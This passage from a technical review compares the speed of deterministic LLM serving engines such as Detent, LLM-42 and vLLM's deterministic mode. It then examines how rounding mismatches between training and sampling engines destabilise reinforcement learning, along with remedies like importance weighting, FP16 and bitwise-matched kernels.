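| 18 | 2.84 s | 10.6 s | 3.7 |

At the higher rate, the slowest 1 per cent of requests took at least 71.1 seconds in deterministic mode and 17.4 in standard mode.

Xin and colleagues set their loads as fractions of the standard engine's maximum throughput, so at the top load, an engine half as fast receives twice the work it can do. On one workload, median latency reached 6.1 times Detent's in SGLang's deterministic mode and 9.2 times in vLLM's. The researchers note that the queue kept growing in both runs.

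They therefore repeated some tests at 67 to 100 per cent of each engine's own maximum, so that no queue grew without limit. In these tests, vLLM's deterministic mode on Llama-3.1-70B with chats, and SGLang's on Qwen3-30B-A3B with documents, took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. An operator who can add servers should use these lower ratios to estimate the extra hardware needed. Users would experience the higher ratios if the operator switched on a deterministic mode without adding servers.

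The table's range for Detent, 1.04 to 1.17, comes from averages over the loads in each workload, whereas the ranges for the two deterministic modes cover individual loads. At individual loads, Detent's median latency was between 1.01 and 1.22 times the standard engine's. This makes little difference to the comparison, because the lowest result for either deterministic mode was 1.59.

### Who tuned the baseline, and when

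LLM-42, CoRun, Detent and Vosti each compare a new system with other teams' software. Each team knew how to get the best performance from its own system and chose the workloads.

Part of Detent's speed advantage comes from tuning. Xin and colleagues tuned it for each workload but ran the deterministic modes with their built-in settings. They report that, in the comparison with SGLang's deterministic mode, tuning alone accounts for a factor of 1.34 on Llama-3.1-70B and 1.67 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The full advantage was a factor of 2.4 to 2.6, so untuned Detent would still be roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. They also checked that they had not handicapped the standard engine, and found that its matrix multiplication and all-reduce kernels were, if anything, slightly faster than Detent's.

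A baseline can also go out of date within months. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to their newer version of SGLang and found that SGLang's own deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast as on the version Gond and colleagues had used. LLM-42's throughput hardly changed, at 0.987 times the original.

That improvement reversed a published ranking of LLM-42 and SGLang's deterministic mode. In Gond and colleagues' offline tests, LLM-42 was faster on seven of eight workloads, even when every request needed checking, and 6 per cent slower on the eighth, ShareGPT. Xin and colleagues' ratios imply that on the newer code, SGLang's deterministic mode had about 1.85 times LLM-42's throughput on ShareGPT and 1.10 times on long documents. Zhao and colleagues also found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's deterministic mode when every request needed repeatable output.

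The gap between SGLang's deterministic and standard modes also shrank. Xin and colleagues used the same model and chats as Gond and colleagues and, at 12 to 18 requests per second, measured a median latency in deterministic mode only 39 to 49 per cent above standard. They used a faster version of the H100, so the newer code does not account for all of the improvement.

vLLM's deterministic mode was slower than SGLang's in two independent comparisons. In Xin and colleagues' tests, its median latency averaged 3.4 to 5.7 times Detent's, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 times for SGLang's mode. Qin and colleagues ran the newer vLLM 0.28.0 on an H200 GPU. Their own engine, Vosti, decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes but more slowly than SGLang's.

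Vosti, a small research engine that also fixes its kernels in advance, completed simulated AI agent sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's modes. Its lead despite fixed kernels suggests that much of vLLM's slowdown is avoidable. vLLM has since allowed faster kernels and a faster all-reduce in its batch-invariant mode, so these ratios may overstate Vosti's lead over the current release.

### Detent against LLM-42

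LLM-42 checks only requests marked for checking, so one might expect it to outperform Detent when few are marked. Xin and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on one H100. The latency columns give LLM-42's median latency divided by Detent's, and the throughput columns give Detent's throughput divided by LLM-42's, so values above 1 favour Detent in both.

| Requests needing repeatable output | Latency, 12 requests per second | Latency, 18 requests per second | Throughput, chats | Throughput, long documents |
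|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.02 | 3.25 | 1.73 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 3.95 | 5.15 | 2.15 | 1.22 |

LLM-42 leads only on long documents when few requests are checked, and by at most 2.6 per cent. In the online test, Detent's median latency was 3.5 to 5.1 per cent higher than the standard engine's.

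The first row is surprising because LLM-42 checks only 2 per cent of the requests. It also conflicts with the result from Gond and colleagues, who measured a median latency only 3 per cent above standard with the same share checked, at 12 requests per second, whereas Xin and colleagues' figures imply about 20 per cent. The LLM-42 prototype's pauses for checking would take up a larger share of the time on a faster GPU with a faster engine. Both the GPU and the code base changed between the two tests, so we can't tell which mattered more.

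The pauses are a feature of the prototype, and Gond and colleagues suggest ways to reduce them, such as running checks on only part of the GPU. They had already reduced delays by checking several requests together. At 12 requests per second, all needing checks, the slowest 1 per cent of requests took at least 56 seconds when LLM-42 checked one request at a time with the best window size, and at least 34 or 35 seconds when it checked several together. For SGLang's deterministic mode, the figure was 28 seconds.

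Xin and colleagues planned a test of whether their port of LLM-42 was fair, and the port at first failed it by 44 per cent. The test measured LLM-42 relative to SGLang's deterministic mode, which had become faster in the meantime. After seeing the results, they changed the test to compare LLM-42's throughput directly. Their explanation that the faster mode caused the failure is convincing because the size of the failure matches the mode's speedup, but a comparison by a third group would be stronger evidence.

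### When the traffic no longer matches the tuning

Detent's settings stay fixed during serving, so its speed depends on a forecast of the traffic. Xin and colleagues tested what happens when that forecast is wrong.

Detent was tuned for short chats on Qwen3-30B-A3B and then given documents of about 8,000 tokens. At the middle of three loads, its median latency was 4.17 times that of a system tuned for those documents. The median wait for the first token rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds. This 20-fold increase suggests that requests had begun to queue. If so, the kernels slowed down by less than a factor of 4.17.

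Other mismatches caused much smaller slowdowns. Settings for documents slowed down chats on the same model by at most 24 per cent. On Llama-3.1-70B, the worst mismatch in either direction caused a 22 per cent slowdown. When only the volume of traffic changed, one group of settings was on average within 2.7 per cent of the best on the Qwen model and within 1.1 per cent on Llama.

Detent was up to 233 per cent slower with its default settings than with tuned ones on the Qwen model in SGLang, and up to 103 per cent slower on Llama. An operator with steady traffic can therefore expect ratios close to the published ones. An operator whose traffic alternates between chats and documents needs separate servers for each, or has to keep changing the settings.

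### Other types of GPU

Most of these measurements come from NVIDIA's H100 or the closely related H200. Xin and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B on the newer B200. With default settings, Detent's latency was 1.29 times the standard engine's on chats and 2.34 times on long documents that arrived without a queue. Tuning lowered these ratios to 1.07 and 1.09. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.49 times as long as tuned Detent on the chats and 2.38 times as long on the documents.

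In September 2026, Cooper and colleagues timed their ReproFuse kernels, which are designed for the stricter goal of matching bits across GPU types, against LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With three models, four sets of test questions and batches of 32, ReproFuse was faster in all 36 combinations. It ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S.

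The gain depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits the GPU. A linear layer performs one multiplication and one addition per weight for each request, and a BF16 weight takes two bytes. For $M$ requests and $n$ weights, the number of operations per byte is

$$\frac{2Mn}{2n} = M,$$

or 32 in these tests. In the time it takes to read one byte from memory, the FP32 circuits can perform 12.5 operations on the A100, 25.6 on the H100 and 106 on the L40S. The L40S therefore spends much of its time waiting for data. LayerCast converts the weights to FP32 before each multiplication and reads four bytes per weight, while ReproFuse reads two and converts them inside the core. The saving helps most on the GPU where memory is the bottleneck. ReproFuse can gain more than a factor of two because it also removes the separate conversion step.

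Prefill gains less because one pass over the weights processes thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits its speed. During prefill, ReproFuse's kernels reached about 85 per cent of cuBLAS's throughput.

Matching bits across GPU types also changes which GPU is fastest. ReproFuse doesn't use tensor cores, which are the H100's main advantage. For most layers, ReproFuse's decode multiplications ran faster on the L40S, which has the highest FP32 throughput of the three GPUs. Small multiplications also left much of the larger H100 idle.

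These speedups are relative to LayerCast, which took 4.5 to 4.7 times as long as BF16 on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in the A6000 tests described earlier. If that ratio held on these GPUs, ReproFuse would still take about 1.5 times as long as ordinary BF16 inference, even with a 3.1-fold speedup.

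## Reinforcement learning experiments with matched training and sampling

A rounding difference that changes no tokens can still harm reinforcement learning, because the training program uses the token probabilities to update the model. Most users would not notice such a difference when a server only answers questions.

### Two engines with the same weights

In each training step, a sampling engine such as vLLM generates several answers to each problem, and a grader gives each a reward, such as 1 if the final number is right and 0 if wrong. A separate training engine then recomputes the probability of every token in those answers and updates the weights to make higher-reward answers more probable.

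Write $\mu$ for the sampling engine's probabilities and $\pi$ for the training engine's. The simplest method, REINFORCE, moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big],$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The formula averages over answers drawn from $\pi$, but the actual answers come from $\mu$. Both engines load the same weights, so the method assumes that the two agree, and rounding makes them differ slightly.

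Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, show the consequence with a case in which every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the next token $v$ comes from $\pi$, the average update is

$$\sum_v \pi_v \nabla_\theta \log \pi_v = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_v = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

If the token comes from the sampling engine's distribution $\mu$, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_v$ is $\sum_v \mu_v \nabla_\theta \log \pi_v$, which is generally not zero. It moves the training engine's probabilities $\pi$ towards $\mu$. The sampling engine then loads the new weights and again rounds differently from the training engine, so $\mu$ changes too. Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift and argue that it builds up over many steps.

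Importance weighting corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each token's update by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\log \frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}\right],$$

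which is zero only if the two engines agree completely.

Small errors compound over a long text. If the divergence averages 0.001 per token, it adds up to about 4.1 over 4,096 tokens, and a typical answer has a ratio of $e^{-4.1}$, or about 1/60. The ratios still average 1 across all possible answers, so a few answers must have very large ratios, which dominate the weighted update and make it noisy.

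Training programs therefore cap large ratios (truncation) or drop the tokens or answers that have them (masking). Both reduce the noise but bring back some of the bias.

### Three runs by Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines did three runs training a Qwen 2.5-VL model with 8 billion parameters on math problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The runs differed in how they handled the mismatch between training and sampling.

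| Run | KL divergence between the engines | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Spiked at about step 318 | Collapsed partway through |
| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Rose smoothly |
| Identical bits in both engines | 0 throughout | Rose smoothly |

The first run left the mismatch uncorrected and collapsed. The other two both trained smoothly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer identical bits to importance weighting. The post doesn't report how much longer the run with identical bits took.

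### Detent's training runs

Xin and colleagues built a trainer that uses the same kernels and fixed settings as Detent, their serving system. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B for 100 steps on grade-school mathematics and counted how many tokens had bit-for-bit identical log probabilities in the training and serving engines. Between 1.0 and 47.7 per cent of tokens matched in the standard setup, while all of them matched at every step with Detent.

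Many of the differences may have been tiny, so a second experiment tested whether they harmed training. It used a test from *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, try each problem in a large mathematics set 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved in 20 to 80 per cent of tries. The model can already solve each of these problems some of the time, so a sound training method should bring it close to a perfect score.

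Xin and colleagues trained on these problems in BF16 with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. In the standard setup, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's AIME 2024 score fell from 29.2 to 8.5 per cent. With training and sampling matched bit for bit, the KL divergence stayed at 0 through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843.

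That run took 18 per cent longer per token than the standard one, with most of the extra time spent in training rather than sampling. In the Llama experiment, sampling took 3 per cent longer per token and the whole step at most 4 per cent longer. The slowdown was larger in separate sampling tests with 1,024-token answers, where throughput was 8 to 16 per cent below standard.

### VeXact: more models and several seeds

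*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test of whether the mismatch causes collapse. Its sampling engine, VeXact, uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine, and all the kernels are batch-invariant. The experiments compared VeXact with vLLM and left the rest of the training setup unchanged.

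In REINFORCE training of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Training the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts, was also less stable with vLLM than with VeXact.

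GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so it needs each token's probability from before the first update. A program can recompute these old probabilities in the training engine or take them from the sampling engine. Zhong and colleagues tried both on Qwen3-1.7B. With recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. With the sampling engine's values, the reward fell to about 0.4. VeXact kept the reward at about 0.93 and was also the more stable engine with two other random seeds, another set of problems and a small Llama model.

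They also checked whether updates changed the sampling engine's token probabilities as intended. During the first ten steps of a run with the standard engine, 17.3 per cent of token log probabilities moved in the wrong direction, for example falling when the answer had earned an above-average reward. With VeXact, none did. Qi and colleagues describe a related problem that importance weighting can't remove. The weighting corrects the update, but training still optimizes the model for the training engine, while users get answers from the sampling engine.

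### Cheaper remedies

Importance weighting does not change either engine's kernels. Qi and colleagues estimate that the usual versions take up about 25 per cent of training, because the training engine must process each answer an extra time. They also proposed the simpler remedy of running both engines in FP16 instead of BF16. FP16's finer rounding made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. The following results come from their 1,460-problem test, which they ran in two training frameworks.

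| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction for the mismatch | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, truncated weights for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, masked weights for whole answers | 95% | Stable but slow to improve |
| FP16, plain importance weighting | 99% | Stable |

FP16 didn't slow down training, but it has a narrow range of magnitudes, so the program has to scale up small gradients to keep them from rounding to zero. Qi and colleagues expect that values in very large models could also exceed the top of the range. Sampling in FP32 while training in BF16 was stable too, but made sampling nearly three times slower.

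The 99 per cent reached with FP16 can't be compared directly with Detent's reward of 0.843 on the same problems, because Xin and colleagues report their run only to step 600 and Qi and colleagues' runs went on for much longer. Still, training in FP16 was stable without new kernels or extra time, so it is the obvious remedy to try first.

Changing the number format may not always prevent collapse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Precision* that it did not in their tests. On Qwen3-4B-Base, truncating the weight for each token was the only version of importance weighting that prevented collapse. In Qi and colleagues' test, that version failed and masking whole answers worked. The best correction evidently depends on the model and training settings.

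*Beyond Precision* also shows that the mismatch grew as training went on, and that cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept it small. The paper derives a bound on the error in the update, and this bound grows with the square of the answer's length. In the tests, answers lengthened from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, which raises the bound at least ninefold. The paper proposes halving the learning rate at intervals, starting after such a jump. This reduces the damage from rounding without changing any kernel.

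Zhong and colleagues measured how well corrections work by comparing them with VeXact, which runs the same training without a mismatch. Capping each token's ratio at 2 and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch brought the reward close to VeXact's. A well-chosen correction may therefore work nearly as well as bitwise-identical training and sampling for an operator who only wants stable training. But Zhong and colleagues point out that the thresholds are hard to choose without such a reference run, and that rejecting answers can discard useful ones.

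Marek and Ryabinin's own remedy, score centering, subtracts the drift term. It requires the sampling engine to save only its 128 highest log probabilities for each token. In their tests, score centering matched or beat importance weighting when they deliberately rounded the sampling engine's weights more coarsely. With mild rounding, an uncorrected run of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base stayed stable for 800 steps and did about as well as the corrected runs. They had trouble finding natural mismatches severe enough to separate the best methods in short runs.

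### How much of the mismatch comes from batching?

The sampling and training engines can produce identical bits only with batch invariance, because the sampling engine decodes token by token and the training engine processes whole answers at once. As Thinking Machines notes, a trainer can't reproduce the sampling engine's bits if that engine gives different results for identical requests.

Batch invariance alone does not make training and sampling match, and two experiments suggest that other causes of mismatch are larger. Xin and colleagues tested batch-invariant operations in both engines, but with different kernels. Between 9.9 and 63.9 per cent of tokens matched, compared with 1.0 to 47.7 per cent in the standard setup, so as many as nine in ten still differed even without batch effects. The batch-invariant setup also took 1.47 times as long per token as the standard one, a larger slowdown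 than Detent's, and was less effective.

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the TBIK kernels to give the same bits on any number of GPUs, ran the other experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on grade-school math, splitting the model's matrices across four GPUs for sampling but not for training. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the KL divergence between the sampling and training engines but left a noticeable gap, and adding TBIK brought the divergence to zero. The share of test problems solved on the first try was 0.60 with standard kernels, 0.68 with batch-invariant kernels and 0.73 with TBIK added.

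These scores are weak evidence of a benefit to the trained model. The experiment used 256 questions for training and 64 for testing, so the difference between 0.68 and 0.73 is about three test questions. Producing identical bits also slowed inference. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B, batch-invariant kernels increased latency by 10 to 33 per cent, and adding TBIK brought the total increase to 22 to 63 per cent.

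In mixture-of-experts models, the choice of experts magnifies small differences. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared vLLM with a training engine on about 12 million tokens for each of two Qwen1.5 models. The difference in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a token with probability $p$, exceeded 1 for 0.028 per cent of tokens in the model without experts, where the largest difference was 2.1, and for 1.13 per cent in the mixture of experts, where the largest was 19.4. In a smaller sample from the mixture-of-experts model, the two engines chose the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8 per cent of positions.

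Such extreme tokens make exact importance weighting noisy. Yu and colleagues calculated that, for the mixture-of-experts model after some reinforcement learning, their bound on the update's error is more than 20 times larger with exact weights than with no weighting.

Differences in kernels, GPU counts and expert choices therefore probably account for more of the mismatch than batching does. Nobody can yet put a percentage on each cause, because a token matches only when every cause is absent. VeXact's comparisons don't separate the causes either, since it introduced shared kernels and batch invariance together. A run with shared kernels but without batch invariance would measure the effect of batching more directly.

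### Few models, one kind of task

All the runs with bitwise-identical training and sampling used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The models had between 1 and 30 billion parameters, and most were Qwen models or derived from them, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Zhong and colleagues list the focus on mathematics as a limitation and plan to test programming.

Large training systems also need to correct for a mismatch that remains even if the kernels match bit for bit. To keep the GPUs busy, these systems often let the sampling engine continue with old weights while the training engine computes new ones. An AI agent's task can last hours or days, according to Marek and Ryabinin, so different parts of one answer may come from different versions of the model. In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that score centering can fail when the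 model has moved far from the version that generated the answers, and added a penalty on the KL divergence to keep the two close.
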